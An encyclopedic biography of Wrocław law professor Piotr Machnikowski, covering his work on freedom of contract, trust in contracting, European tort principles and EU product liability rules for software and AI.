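# Piotr Machnikowski: civil law professor in Wrocław and European tort scholar

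## Education, the Wrocław chair and his books on contract law

Piotr Machnikowski (born 1974) is a Polish professor of private law at the University of Wrocław, where he has headed the Department of Civil Law and Private International Law since 2007. His profile at the European Law Institute, an independent membership body that researches and proposes European legislation, lists the law of obligations as his main field. He has been a member of the institute since 2011. Most of his Polish books concern contracts and the Civil Code. Lawyers in other countries are more likely to have read his work on liability for harm, since he edited a comparative study of product liability in 2016 and has advised the European Commission on liability for new technologies. He has more than a hundred publications, according to his entry in Legal 500, a directory of law firms.

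The law of obligations is the part of private law about what one person owes another, chiefly under contracts and for wrongful harm. If a builder and a customer agree on the construction of a house, the builder owes the house and the customer owes the price. A driver who knocks down a stranger may owe compensation without any agreement between them. This falls under tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate harm that is not simply a breach of contract.

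A duty to compensate can arise with or without fault. Under fault-based liability, defendants are liable only if they fell short of the required standard of conduct, so an injured pedestrian will usually have to show that the driver was speeding or not watching the road. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so if a kettle with a faulty switch burns its owner, a court applying strict liability does not consider how careful the factory was. The choice between the two rules matters most when carelessness is hard to prove.

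### Degrees and posts

Machnikowski studied law at Wrocław and has made his academic career there. According to the European Law Institute, he joined the faculty in 1998, three years before he received his doctorate.

A Polish academic career has three formal steps: the doctorate, the habilitation and the title of professor. Legal scholars have traditionally earned the habilitation, a postdoctoral degree, with a substantial book. The President, not the university, confers the title of professor by decree. *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 4 sierpnia 2011 r* (2011), one such decree in the official gazette Monitor Polski, lists people who already hold the habilitation. The title is separate from any post, so a scholar can head a department without it.

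According to the University of Wrocław archive's list of doctorates (*wykaz doktoratów za lata 1945-2015*), his doctoral thesis was "Weksel własny in blanco", on the blank promissory note. He defended it on 5 November 2001. A promissory note is a signed promise to pay a sum of money. In a blank one, the signer leaves out some particulars, often the amount or the date, and the creditor fills them in later as the two have agreed. The signer takes a considerable risk, because if the creditor writes in too high a figure and passes the note on, a new holder who acquired it in good faith can generally enforce that figure. Nine years later, Machnikowski returned at book length to the question of whose trust the law should protect, and at whose expense.

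Machnikowski earned his habilitation at the University of Wrocław with the monograph "Swoboda umów według art. 353¹ KC. Konstrukcja prawna", published in 2005. The university's list of habilitations gives the same title, with a resolution dated 9 October 2006. PGE's *Appointment of the Supervisory Board members* (2015), a stock-exchange notice from a Polish energy company, records that he became a legal counsel in 2004, between his doctorate and habilitation, and received the title of professor in 2011. He took over the department in 2007. According to the notice, by 2015 he sat on the editorial boards of two Polish law journals, *Studia Prawa Prywatnego* and *Przegląd Prawa i Administracji*, and of *Opinio Iuris in Comparatione*.

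### Freedom of contract

Machnikowski's habilitation book, *Swoboda umów według art 353¹ kc* (2005), is a 377-page study of a single sentence of the Civil Code. Article 353¹ lets parties who conclude a contract arrange their legal relationship as they see fit, provided that neither its content nor its purpose conflicts with the nature of the relationship, with statute or with the principles of social coexistence. The article has a raised digit because Parliament inserted it into the existing Code in July 1990, during the first stage of the reforms that followed communist rule. Article 55 of the interwar Code of Obligations had already protected freedom of contract, and legal writers now also derive it from the Constitution's provisions on liberty and economic freedom.

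The article means that people are not limited to the contracts the Code describes, such as sale, lease and loan. Two companies may combine parts of these or invent an arrangement that no statute mentions, and a court will enforce it. Anita Bazylewicz, writing on the same article, notes disagreement about how far this freedom extends. One commentator, M. Gutowski, includes the right to end a contract freely.

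Statute is the easiest of the three limits to apply. The parties can agree to depart from some rules of the Code but not others. For instance, a supplier cannot exclude in advance its liability for intentionally harming the customer, and a clause that does so is void even if the customer clearly accepted it.

The principles of social coexistence are an open-ended standard of decency that was inherited from the socialist period and works much like the "good morals" standard in other European codes. Judges use them against contracts that no specific rule forbids but that one side obtained on grossly unfair terms. A party can therefore seldom be sure beforehand that a harsh but lawful clause will survive.

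The nature of the relationship has caused the most difficulty. It was new to the Code in 1990, and it can mean at least two things. On a broad reading, it protects whatever makes something an obligation, so a promise to pay "if I still feel like it" is not binding, nor is a clause that leaves one party free to decide whether it owes anything. On a narrower reading, each type of contract has its own nature, so parties who call their deal a lease could not remove the features that make it one. The second reading is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to let people depart from the standard types, unless only a few features of each type count as essential.

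The limits apply to a contract's purpose as well as its content. A warehouse lease may have unobjectionable terms and still be invalid if both parties intend the warehouse to store stolen goods. Bazylewicz notes that R. Trzaskowski, in another book on article 353¹ published in 2005, pointed out that legal writers often pass over purpose because they treat it as a by-product of the freedom to shape content.

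Judging by their titles, Trzaskowski's 2005 book concerns the limits of freedom of contract, while Machnikowski's, published the same year and subtitled "legal construction", concerns the prior question of what sort of rule article 353¹ is. One answer found in Polish writing is that freedom of contract is a competence. Skrodzka and Skrodzki (2008) take this view in *Źródła zasady swobody umów oraz wybrane aspekty jej granic*, treating it as part of a wider autonomy that also covers one-sided acts, such as a will, and the resolutions of collective bodies.

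A competence, unlike a permission, lets people change legal rights. Someone permitted to walk across a field changes nobody's rights by doing so, but two people who sign a contract change their own. Before signing, neither could sue the other over the price, and afterwards one of them can. On this view, the three limits mark where the power to create duties ends. Parties who overstep them have failed to make a binding rule, but they have not necessarily done anything wrong and do not necessarily owe anyone damages. Usually the clause is void and the rest of the contract stands, if the parties would have concluded it without that clause.

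### Trust between the parties

Machnikowski also wrote about what should happen when someone agrees to a contract because of a belief that turns out to be false, a question that Article 353¹, which concerns what people may agree, does not settle. He discussed it in a ten-page essay on the grounds of civil liability for disappointed trust, *Uwagi wstępne o podstawach odpowiedzialności cywilnej za zawiedzione zaufanie* (2006), and then in a second monograph, *Prawne instrumenty ochrony zaufania przy zawieraniu umowy* (2010), on the legal instruments that protect trust when a contract is made. *Zaufanie* means trust, though English contract lawyers would often say "reliance". Gajek (2012) reviewed the book in *O książce prof. Dra hab. Piotra Machnikowskiego*, a six-page article in the journal *Casus*.

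About half of the book deals with trust as a social fact before the detailed treatment of legal rules begins, which is unusual for a book on contract law. Machnikowski discusses the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens, then theorists who treat trust as a rational calculation, including James Coleman and Russell Hardin. In Hardin's view, I trust you when I believe you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, typically because you want our dealings to continue. After sections on moral trust, social roles and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, Machnikowski turns to game theory, including the prisoner's dilemma and a one-sided trust game.

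The trust game shows why lawyers might care. Suppose Anna must decide whether to pay Bartek in advance. If she refuses, both end with nothing. If she pays and he delivers, each gains 10. If she pays and he disappears, he gains 15 and she loses 10. A purely selfish Bartek would disappear, and Anna can see this, so she refuses and both miss a gain of 10. If a court would make Bartek repay Anna's loss of 10, cheating would leave him with 5 while delivering would still bring him 10, so Anna could safely pay first.

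People often keep their contracts without a court's involvement because they want more business or fear for their reputation. The third chapter therefore treats trust and law as tools of social control that need coordinating. It has sections on the risks of contracting, unequal information and the dangers of legal protection. One such danger is that if the law always rescued people who misplaced their trust, nobody would have much reason to check anything before signing.

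The remaining chapters sort the legal rules by what a party was trusting in. They begin with the belief that an effective contract exists. The law may bind a person whose conduct the other side could reasonably read as consent. If someone signs for a company without authority, the other side may have trusted the company, the signatory or both, and Machnikowski discusses the two kinds of trust separately. According to his headings, trust gets no protection where the other party lacked the legal capacity to contract, so a seller who deals with a person with severe dementia, unaware of the condition, bears the loss.

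The next beliefs, about the content of the deal, show how fulfilling an expectation differs from undoing a contract. For example, a buyer pays 100,000 złoty for a packing machine because the seller told her before they signed that it handles 1,000 boxes an hour, but it handles only 600. A machine of the promised speed would be worth 120,000 złoty, while this one is worth 70,000. She has also spent 5,000 on transport.

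She can first argue that the speed became part of the contract. Machnikowski treats interpreting the parties' declarations as a way of giving effect to expectations, and he discusses the binding force of statements made before the contract in a separate section. If she succeeds, the contract stands and the seller must supply what he described or pay the difference of 50,000. With the payment, she has a machine and money worth 120,000 in total, the same value she would have had if the statement had been true.

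The buyer's other option is to rely on the rules on mistake and deceit, which Machnikowski groups with those on exploitation as restitutionary protection of trust. She withdraws her consent, returns the machine and gets her 100,000 back. A seller who caused her mistake cannot prevent this by showing that he honestly believed the figure. But she loses the 20,000 profit the bargain would have brought and does not recover the 5,000 for transport.

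| | Contract | Buyer receives | Buyer's position before transport costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling the expectation | Stands | 50,000 złoty, and keeps the machine | 20,000 ahead |
| Undoing the deal | Falls away | 100,000 złoty, and returns the machine | Back where she began |

A buyer is sometimes better off returning the machine than seeking fulfilment. If it had been overpriced from the start, worth only 80,000 even at full speed, fulfilment would yield 10,000 and leave her with a bad bargain. The seller's interests are the opposite, which is one reason for courts to be careful about treating sales talk as a promise. Machnikowski devotes a section to the problem of extending the protection of a party's justified expectations.

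The last chapter covers tort, under which the buyer who has undone the contract could claim her 5,000 in transport costs. Machnikowski discusses the objective wrongfulness of the act separately from the fault of the person who committed it, and the buyer would have to prove both. If the seller copied the machine's speed from the manufacturer's brochure and had no reason to doubt it, the seller may have to take the machine back but owe her nothing for the lorry.

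More than forty pages of the book cover a harder case, in which a buyer acquires a bicycle, a flat or a debt from someone who had no right to sell it. If the law protects the buyer's trust that the seller had this right, the true owner loses the property despite having made no statement to anyone. Machnikowski discusses land, movable goods, claims, sham transactions and inherited property in turn, then draws conclusions about the Polish rules as a whole. A shorter chapter covers information that one negotiator gives another, trusting them not to misuse it.

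### Commentaries and handbooks

Much of his other Polish work is legal commentary, which practising lawyers use daily. SAKIG's *Piotr Machnikowski*, his profile at the arbitration court of the Polish Chamber of Commerce, lists *Kodeks cywilny. Komentarz*, the Civil Code commentary he edits with Edward Gniewek, a property lawyer who also took both his doctorate and his habilitation at Wrocław. The commentary prints the Code article by article and explains how courts and scholars have interpreted each one. Machnikowski was writing for it by 2006, when Gniewek was the sole editor, and was co-editor by the eighth edition in 2017. Bazylewicz cites Machnikowski's entry on article 353¹ in that edition, which brought the subject of his habilitation to a wider readership.

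Machnikowski co-wrote volumes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of *System Prawa Prywatnego* ("System of Private Law"), a multi-volume treatise arranged by subject. Their topics include the general part of civil law, property and the general part of the law of obligations. Readers who don't know Polish can use *Contract Law in Poland*, which he wrote with Justyna Balcarczyk and Monika Drela, both of whom had earned their doctorates at Wrocław in the previous decade.

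He and K. Lis-Zarrias also edited a commentary on the 2017 Polish act on claims for harm caused by breaches of competition law. The act covers, for example, customers' claims against a cartel of suppliers that overcharged them for years. These are tort claims based on fault, but the act reverses the usual burden of proof, so the infringer has to pay unless it shows that it was not at fault.

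## European research groups and the 2016 study of product liability

According to the European Law Institute, Machnikowski began his international research in the Acquis Group, which worked mainly on contract law, and is now a member of the European Group on Tort Law. Both groups consist of academics who write model rules. The rules do not bind courts, but legislators can copy them, and judges can consult them when national law is unclear.

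### From contract law to the European Law Institute

The European Research Group on Existing EC Private Law, known as the Acquis Group, drew general principles from existing EU private law, which had developed through separate directives on matters such as doorstep selling, timeshares and package travel. Grigoleit and Tomasic (2012), in *Acquis Principles*, describe a group of more than fifty scholars. Small teams each drafted rules on one topic, two committees revised the drafts, and the whole group voted on them at meetings twice a year. The results went into the Draft Common Frame of Reference, an academic model code for European private law.

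Grigoleit and Tomasic mainly criticize the group for turning rules for consumers into rules for everyone. For instance, the drafters used a directive on consumer sales to derive a general duty to give the other party whatever information about the goods it could reasonably expect, even when both parties are companies. Machnikowski's 2010 book on trust had discussed the dangers of such protection. A broad duty to inform also helps a buyer who merely regrets the bargain and looks for something the seller failed to mention.

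The European Law Institute (ELI) has a wider remit than either group. It was founded in June 2011, inspired by the American Law Institute, and now has about 1,800 individual members, including judges, practising lawyers and academics. Machnikowski joined in its first year and has sat on its Council since 2021. He co-wrote several of its papers on liability for software and AI.

### The Principles of European Tort Law

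The European Group on Tort Law dates from 1992, when Jaap Spier, then a professor at Tilburg, brought together scholars to compare their countries' tort laws. The Institute for European Tort Law, a Vienna body that works with the group, says one method is to analyse the same hypothetical accident under each national law. This shows where countries reach different results and where they reach the same result through different legal reasoning.

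In 2005 the European Group on Tort Law published the Principles of European Tort Law (PETL), a set of non-binding model rules with a commentary. The group presented them as a proposal for a future system, not just a summary of what European laws have in common. Machnikowski was not yet a member, but he had joined by 2023, when a conference biography described him as one.

Article 1:101 of the PETL gives three main reasons for making someone pay for another person's damage: their own fault, their abnormally dangerous activity, or the conduct of an auxiliary, such as an employee, acting within their role. Article 5:101 sets out the second, which is strict liability. An activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes all due care, and is not "a matter of common usage". A risk can be significant because harm is likely or would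 be severe.

A company that blasts rock near a village would probably meet both conditions, so it would have to pay for cracked walls even if it laid the charges carefully. A motorist would not meet them, because driving is common, although cars injure far more people than quarrying does. Oertel (2024), in *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law*, attributes this narrow rule to strong disagreement among the group's original members. Most European countries impose strict liability more widely. The Polish Civil Code, for example, applies it to motor vehicles and to businesses that run on steam, gas, electricity or similar forces.

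Article 5:102 accommodates these differences by letting national laws add other strict liabilities. It also allows new categories by analogy with comparable risks, unless national law provides otherwise. According to Winiger (2024), in *Introduction*, the group's members agree that strict liability is the part of the PETL that most urgently needs revision, and they began drafting new provisions in 2023.

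Article 4:202, on enterprise liability, applies to anyone who runs a lasting business using auxiliaries or technical equipment. The business is liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output, unless it proves that it met the required standard of conduct. A defect means a departure from the standards people can reasonably expect of the enterprise, its products or its services.

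If a bottle of beer explodes in a customer's hand, Article 4:202 requires her to prove that the bottle fell short of what one could expect from such a brewery, and that it injured her. The brewery must then prove that it chose, filled and inspected its bottles with proper care. If it succeeds, she gets nothing under this article, even if nobody discovers why the bottle burst. Liability under Article 4:202 is therefore still based on fault, although the customer doesn't have to find out what went wrong inside the brewery. Steininger (2023), in *Art 4:201 PETL*, places the PETL's more general rule on reversing the burden of proof in a grey area between fault-based and strict liability.

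The drafters wrote no separate rule for defective products because EU law already had one, an assumption that Machnikowski re-examined in 2024.

### The 1985 Directive

That law, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (the 1985 Directive), introduced the first EU-wide rules on producers' liability for defective products. American courts had developed strict product liability earlier. *Product Liability Directive* (Fairgrieve, Howells and colleagues, 2017), a chapter that Machnikowski co-wrote, explains that Europe began to treat the subject as a distinct area of law only after mass product disasters late in the twentieth century. The Council justified the Directive on the grounds that differences between national laws could distort competition and that liability without fault was the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

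A claim can be followed through the Directive with the example of a kettle whose faulty switch starts a fire in its owner's kitchen.

The kettle's manufacturer is liable to the owner, and so is the switch's manufacturer if the switch itself was defective. A supermarket that sells the kettle under its own brand and a company that imported it into the EU also count as producers. An ordinary shop is liable only if nobody can identify the producer, or the importer of an imported kettle, and the shop does not name that company or its own supplier within a reasonable time. If several companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any one of them.

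She must then show that the kettle was defective, meaning that it "does not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect". Judges consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the kettle, what uses it could reasonably expect and when it put the kettle into circulation. A kettle that boils slowly is not defective in this sense, because the test concerns safety and not quality. A kettle also does not become defective merely because a better one later goes on sale.

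The owner has to prove her damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because liability is strict, she can succeed even if the defect came from a worker's untraceable mistake on the assembly line. Strict liability helps her less if the fire destroyed the switch and she can no longer show what was wrong with it.

The Directive covers death and personal injury, so she can claim for the treatment of her burns and for lost earnings. Whether she also receives money for pain depends on national law. She can claim for damaged property only if it is of a type ordinarily meant for private use and she used it mainly that way, and the Directive excludes the first 500 ECU (now euros) of such damage. If the fire destroys furniture worth €2,000, she can recover €1,500. The Directive does not cover the kettle itself, although she may have a contract claim against the shop. If the same fire had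 broken out in a café, an injured waiter could have claimed for his burns, but the café owner could not have claimed for the tables.

The producer can still avoid liability by proving one of several defences, such as that the defect probably arose after it put the kettle into circulation or that the defect resulted from following mandatory public regulations. The most disputed is the development risk defence, under which a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, could not have revealed the defect.

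If a medical implant's coating slowly releases a toxic substance, and no method of detecting that substance existed when the manufacturer sold the implant, the patient bears the loss. If a method did exist, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying it never used the method, even if nobody else in the industry did either. The Council recognised that some countries might think the defence unfair to victims and allowed them to exclude it.

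The victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights under the Directive also end ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless she has already sued. Producers cannot contract out of these rules, and victims keep any other claims they have under national law. The 2024 Directive, which covers software, replaces the current rules in December 2026.

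### European Product Liability

By the 2010s, the question in product liability law was whether rules written for simple products such as kettles could deal with connected devices and engineered tissue. Machnikowski led a comparative study of this question, funded by Poland's National Science Centre. The project brought together scholars from both of his research groups, who held a joint conference in Wrocław in October 2014. *The concept of product and producer in the European product liability directive* (2014), a paper given there, covered two of the terms on which the regime depends.

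The resulting volume, *European Product Liability* (2016), has just over 700 pages. Machnikowski edited it, wrote the introduction and conclusions, and co-wrote the chapter of about ninety pages on the Directive with seven others. Sixteen country reports follow, twelve from Europe and one each from Canada, Israel, South Africa and the United States. Michael Faure, who works on law and economics at Maastricht and Rotterdam, contributed an economic analysis.

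In his *Introduction* (published online in 2017), Machnikowski argues that technology now changes too fast for lawmakers to wait before responding. Most modern tort systems took shape around 1900, when a technology that transformed society, such as steam power or electricity, came along roughly once a century. Twentieth-century legislators could therefore let a new phenomenon settle and take a long time to prepare their response. His example of this older approach is the 1985 Directive. Its timeline supports his point, since the Commission published its first proposal in 1976 and member states had until 1988 to change their laws.

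The technologies he had in mind went well beyond computing. Luke Nottage, who teaches comparative law in Sydney, lists them in the University of Sydney's *Comparing Consumer Product Safety Law for New Markets and Technologies*, including smartphones, cloud services, connected home appliances, robots, autonomous vehicles and the automation of knowledge work, along with genomics, regenerative medicine, nanomaterials, energy storage and 3D printing. Intersentia's description of *European Product Liability* (2016) also includes contour crafting, a way of printing whole buildings.

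Machnikowski thought such products strain the Directive in several ways. They often combine goods with services or intellectual property, and they come from networks of suppliers instead of one manufacturer. Some may invade privacy without injuring anyone, and others could cause catastrophic harm.

His *Conclusions* (2017) begin with what the Directive changed. Before it took effect, victims in every country studied could claim compensation from a producer, usually in contract or by proving fault in tort. Courts in some countries had made tort claims easier by treating the marketing of a dangerous product as a wrong in itself, or by inferring fault from the damage. Spain, Norway and probably Switzerland had some liability without fault. But Austrian and German law limited a company's liability for its employees, a serious gap when a mistake on a production line caused the injury. The Directive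 therefore mattered more in some countries than in others.

Machnikowski devotes the last fifteen pages to new technologies. He examines what should count as a product and as a defect, the development risk defence, who should be liable for composite products, and the time limits, then sets out possible reforms. The time limits may seem technical, but they can decide a case. If engineered tissue causes an illness that appears only twelve years after the producer supplied the tissue, the patient's claim under the Directive will already have expired.

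### Reception

Nottage's review of the book, *Piotr Machnikowski (ed), European Product Liability*, appeared in the *Journal of European Tort Law* in 2019. He highly recommended the book as a comparative reference work and suggested that readers who already know the subject might start with Machnikowski's conclusions. His complaints were minor. The book has no index, and he would have liked a second edition or companion volume to cover more countries, especially the Asian ones that have adopted similar laws.

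He also used the country reports to make a rough estimate of how much product liability litigation each country has.

| Litigation and case law | European countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Very extensive | Austria, France, Germany | United States |
| Extensive | Denmark, England, Italy, Netherlands, Norway | Canada, Israel |
| Rare | Czech Republic, Poland, Spain, Switzerland | South Africa |

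The European countries in the table had the same Directive or laws close to it, so the text of the rules cannot explain the differences. Nottage points to factors such as legal costs, access to evidence and social insurance. In Germany, lawsuits under the Directive's rules became common only after a 2002 reform allowed claims for pain and suffering. Ewa Bagińska, who wrote the Polish report, describes limited legal aid, high costs, slow procedures and problems with expert witnesses. A Polish victim deterred by these problems would gain little from a better definition of "product" unless the costs and procedures also changed.

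Nottage also observed that most of the country reports, especially those from places with little case law, do not closely examine how the Directive would apply to new technologies. Bernhard Koch's chapter on Austria is an exception. The book's argument for reform therefore depends heavily on Machnikowski's reading of the Directive, with few court decisions to test it. This is hard to avoid if, as he argues, legislators must act before cases reach the courts, but it leaves them with less evidence about which gaps will harm people.

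## Advice on European liability rules for software and AI, 2018 to 2024

The European Commission took up the question behind Machnikowski's 2016 book, whether rules written for simple products could handle connected devices. In 2018 it set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies with two formations. The Product Liability Directive Formation advised on how to apply the 1985 Directive and helped prepare guidance on it. The New Technologies Formation considered how liability law more widely, including national rules, should change for AI and other digital technologies.

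Machnikowski was one of the sixteen members of the New Technologies Formation, according to its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). He also belonged to the Product Liability Directive Formation, according to a footnote in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product* (2021), an article he wrote with Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and others.

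### The 2019 report

The New Technologies Formation concluded that national laws already gave victims basic protection, but that some victims would struggle to obtain compensation because digital technology is complex, hard to predict and often changes after it is sold. The group recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can cause significant harm in public places. A company whose delivery robot runs into a pedestrian would have to pay even if it had maintained the robot properly. The group saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, since people or companies could be held liable for the harm.

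The group started from the idea that producers should bear the same liability for digital products as for physical products that serve the same function. A faulty braking program can injure a driver just as a faulty brake disc can, so strict liability should cover both.

The group also wanted this liability to continue after the sale. Suppose a manufacturer sends a car a braking update two years after selling it, and the update causes a crash. Under the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer could argue that the car had no defect when it left the factory. Under the group's proposal, it would be liable because it still controlled the updates. It would also be liable if it caused a crash by failing to send a safety update it had a duty to provide.

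The report's key findings rule out the development risk defence for such defects entirely, but the explanation that follows rules it out only where the producer could predict that unforeseen developments might occur.

Victims would generally still have to show that the technology harmed them. If it was disproportionately hard or expensive to establish how safe the product should have been, or that it fell short, the producer would have to prove that the product was not defective. Producers would have to equip products to record their operation where such records are typically essential for finding out what went wrong. If the records were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume what the victim needed the records to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

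Machnikowski discussed producers' liability under the report in a 2020 article in the *Journal of European Tort Law*. Bertolini and Episcopo objected in 2021 that access to records would not help many victims, because finding and interpreting the relevant data usually takes an engineer. If a smart oven destroys €800 worth of kitchen units and an expert charges €2,000, the owner is unlikely to sue even if the producer hands over the data. Bertolini and Episcopo suggested that the law might instead presume both the defect and the causal link, leaving the producer to disprove them. Their objection is strongest for small claims, since a person with a serious injury has more reason to pay for an expert.

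### Joint work on defects and reform

The burden of proving a defect also depends on what counts as one. In the 2021 article, Machnikowski and ten co-authors compared how courts in thirteen European legal systems decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, and particularly whether courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. They found that courts sometimes do, especially for medicines and design defects, but rarely say so openly.

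Santos Silva and colleagues doubt that the usual American test, which compares the cost of a safer design with the safety it would add, fits the 1985 Directive's aim of sharing risks fairly between producers and victims. They are more open to comparing a product's overall benefits with its overall risks. Under this approach, people might have to tolerate an unavoidable side effect of a medicine but could expect complete safety from a toy. They argue against relying on what people actually expect, because the public may expect perfect safety from autonomous vehicles, though they acknowledge that they know of no research on this point.

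In Koch, Borghetti and colleagues' *Public Consultation on Civil Liability* (2022), Machnikowski and six other scholars responded to a Commission consultation on behalf of the ELI. The same seven then drafted a full replacement for the 1985 Directive, the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022). The draft covers digital products, business property, damaged files and leaked data, and treats a product as defective if its design allows it to become dangerous later, for instance by learning from data.

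On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals, one to replace the 1985 Directive and another on fault-based claims for harm caused by AI. Six of the seven scholars responded in the *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). They supported most of the product liability proposal but thought some of its limits produced odd results. For instance, the owner of a car wrecked by defective tyres could claim for the car if she had bought the tyres separately, but not if the car came with them.

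The ELI's Council approved both the draft and the feedback. They are collective positions, so they do not show which ideas came from Machnikowski.

### Seven gaps in the 1985 Directive

Machnikowski gave his own view in a 2024 article. He asks whether the PETL and the 1985 Directive together still protect victims of defective products adequately, and begins by identifying seven gaps in the Directive.

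The Directive has several gaps because products are no longer just physical objects that stay the same after sale. It covers tangible products, so mass-market software generally falls outside it, even if the software causes serious damage. Where software runs a physical product, courts may struggle to determine how secure that product should have been at a particular moment, because threats change quickly.

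Manufacturers can also alter products after selling them. In Machnikowski's example, a faulty firmware update shuts off a burglar alarm. The burgled homeowner gets no compensation under the Directive because the alarm was not defective when it left the factory. Machnikowski also expects the development risk defence, which producers have seldom used successfully, to become more important as companies develop products faster and keep changing them.

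The Directive's rules on property fit modern working habits poorly. A self-employed designer may use the same laptop for client work and for watching films, but the Directive covers damage to property only if it is used mainly for private purposes. It is also uncertain whether lost data counts as property. When a system combines devices from several manufacturers, the victim may be unable to prove which one was defective, and the manufacturers hold the evidence.

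The last gap concerns online platforms, which may be the only companies a buyer can realistically sue. In another of Machnikowski's examples, someone gets an electric shock from a charger made outside the EU and bought through a global platform. The platform stored and delivered the charger but did not make, import or sell it. The victim can therefore sue only the manufacturer, if anyone can identify it.

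The Directive still protects people whom traditional products harm in typical ways, so Machnikowski does not conclude that it has failed. National law may help some other injured people, but their protection then depends on where they live, and companies face different liabilities in different countries.

### Why the PETL cannot fill them

The Principles of European Tort Law (PETL) are not binding, but Machnikowski tests them as a model for a complete law. Their strict liability rule, article 5:101, covers only abnormally dangerous activities, which do not include making goods. Claims against manufacturers therefore fall under article 4:202, under which a business is liable for harm caused by a defect in its output unless it proves that it took proper care.

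Article 4:202 is wider than the Directive in some respects. It covers services as well as products, so courts do not have to decide whether software is a product or a service. It can apply to a company that fails to recall a product or warn its buyers. It also allows claims for a wider range of harm, potentially including violations of personal data.

Machnikowski's example of a computer game is useful for comparing the rules. A woman buys and downloads a game with a bug that makes her graphics card overheat. Suppose repairing her computer costs €800.

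Her claim under the 1985 Directive fails immediately because a downloaded game is not a product. Her argument would be stronger if she had bought the game on a disc, but she would still have to show that she used the computer mainly for private purposes. Machnikowski points out that she may have used it mainly to write research papers. Even if she succeeded, the Directive's €500 deduction would leave her with €300.

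Under article 4:202 PETL, it makes no difference that she downloaded the game. She must prove that the game fell below the standard reasonably expected of that studio, which may be lower for three friends in a flat than for a multinational publisher. She must also prove that the bug damaged her card. The studio can defend the claim by showing that it developed and tested the game with proper care. Machnikowski thinks a producer may find this difficult but not impossible, especially if its industry has accepted and certified procedures. If the studio succeeds, she bears the whole €800 loss.

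The Commission's 2022 proposal treats software as a product, so the studio would be liable even if it had worked carefully. She could claim the full €800, because the proposal drops the €500 deduction and covers property used for both work and leisure. She would still have to prove that the game was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but the court could order the studio to disclose evidence such as its test results. If the studio refused, the court would presume that the game was defective.

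Machnikowski concludes that Article 4:202 goes as far as fault-based liability can. Its limits matter especially for software, because no studio can test a game on every combination of hardware and even careful studios release bugs. The article is also of little use against online platforms, because the victim would have to show a defect in the platform's own operations, which do not usually affect the safety of the goods sold there.

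Machnikowski considered adding a product liability rule to the PETL but saw no easy way to do it. A rule detailed enough to deal with software and updates would not suit a set of general principles, while a broader rule would require fundamentally reconstructing article 5:101. He therefore hoped that a new directive would close the gaps.

### The 2024 Directive

The EU adopted that law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in October 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. It deals with most of the gaps that Machnikowski identified, but not always in the way he wanted.

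| Gap in the 1985 Directive | Rule in the 2024 Directive |
|---|---|
| Software | Counts as a product |
| Expected level of safety | Courts consider learning, connections to other products and cybersecurity requirements |
| Changes after sale | Manufacturers answer for updates they control and for missing safety updates |
| Development risk defence | Remains, with no exception for learned behaviour |
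| Property and data | Covers mixed-use property, but only data that people do not use for work |
| Proof | Defendants must disclose evidence, and courts can presume a defect or causal link |
| Online platforms | Liable on similar terms to distributors, if buyers could think the platform was the seller |

The preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text prepared for signature, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, but not the content of an e-book or media file. It also explains a stricter limit on claims for data than the Commission had proposed. If the overheating computer also corrupts its owner's files, she can claim for the computer even though she used it partly for work, but she cannot claim for her research papers if she used them for work at all. The proposal excluded only data used exclusively for work.

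The final rules on proof are somewhat more generous to claimants than the proposal, which required a claimant facing excessive difficulties to show that a defect or causal link was likely "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence". The European Law Institute team warned that many courts would read this phrase as requiring more than likelihood, and Machnikowski's article also called for the rule to be refined. The final text omits the phrase. It also lets courts require defendants to present complex evidence in an understandable form, which partly addresses Bertolini and Episcopo's concern about data that only engineers can interpret.

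#### Products that learn

Machnikowski argued that producers should not be able to use the development risk defence when a product becomes unsafe by learning or by collecting data in use. For example, a robot lawnmower that adjusts its routes with experience might start crossing a path where children play. If it injured a child, the manufacturer might argue that no scientific knowledge could have revealed the defect. Under the proposal, courts would consider a product's ability to learn when deciding whether it was defective, but manufacturers could still make this argument.

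The usual argument for the defence, that producers cannot plan for or insure against risks that nobody could know about, is less persuasive for products that learn. The lawnmower's manufacturer may not know what the machine will do, but it knows when it sells the machine that its behaviour will change. The ELI draft offers another way to reach a similar result. If the design lets the lawnmower become dangerous, the design itself is the defect, and the manufacturer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have discovered it.

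The 2024 Directive keeps the defence without the exception Machnikowski wanted. But it refers to knowledge available while the manufacturer still controls the product, including any period when it can send software updates. If the manufacturer receives reports of similar accidents before the child's injury, it may struggle to use the defence. The ELI team had criticised similar wording in the proposal because it seemed to let courts choose between the date of sale and the later period.

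Article 18 of the 2024 Directive also lets countries keep existing exclusions of the defence and, where the public interest justifies it, add new ones for specific types of product. The proposal would have taken away this power.

#### Online platforms

Machnikowski thought the treatment of platforms was the least successful part of the proposal. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the victim can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of the warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching of goods. Platforms and distributors come after these companies, and can generally avoid liability if within a month they name a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier.

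He objected that some fulfilment companies have almost no control over which products enter the EU, whereas platforms help bring in defective goods and lead consumers to expect these goods to be safe. The ELI team proposed placing platforms ahead of fulfilment companies, but the 2024 Directive keeps the Commission's order.

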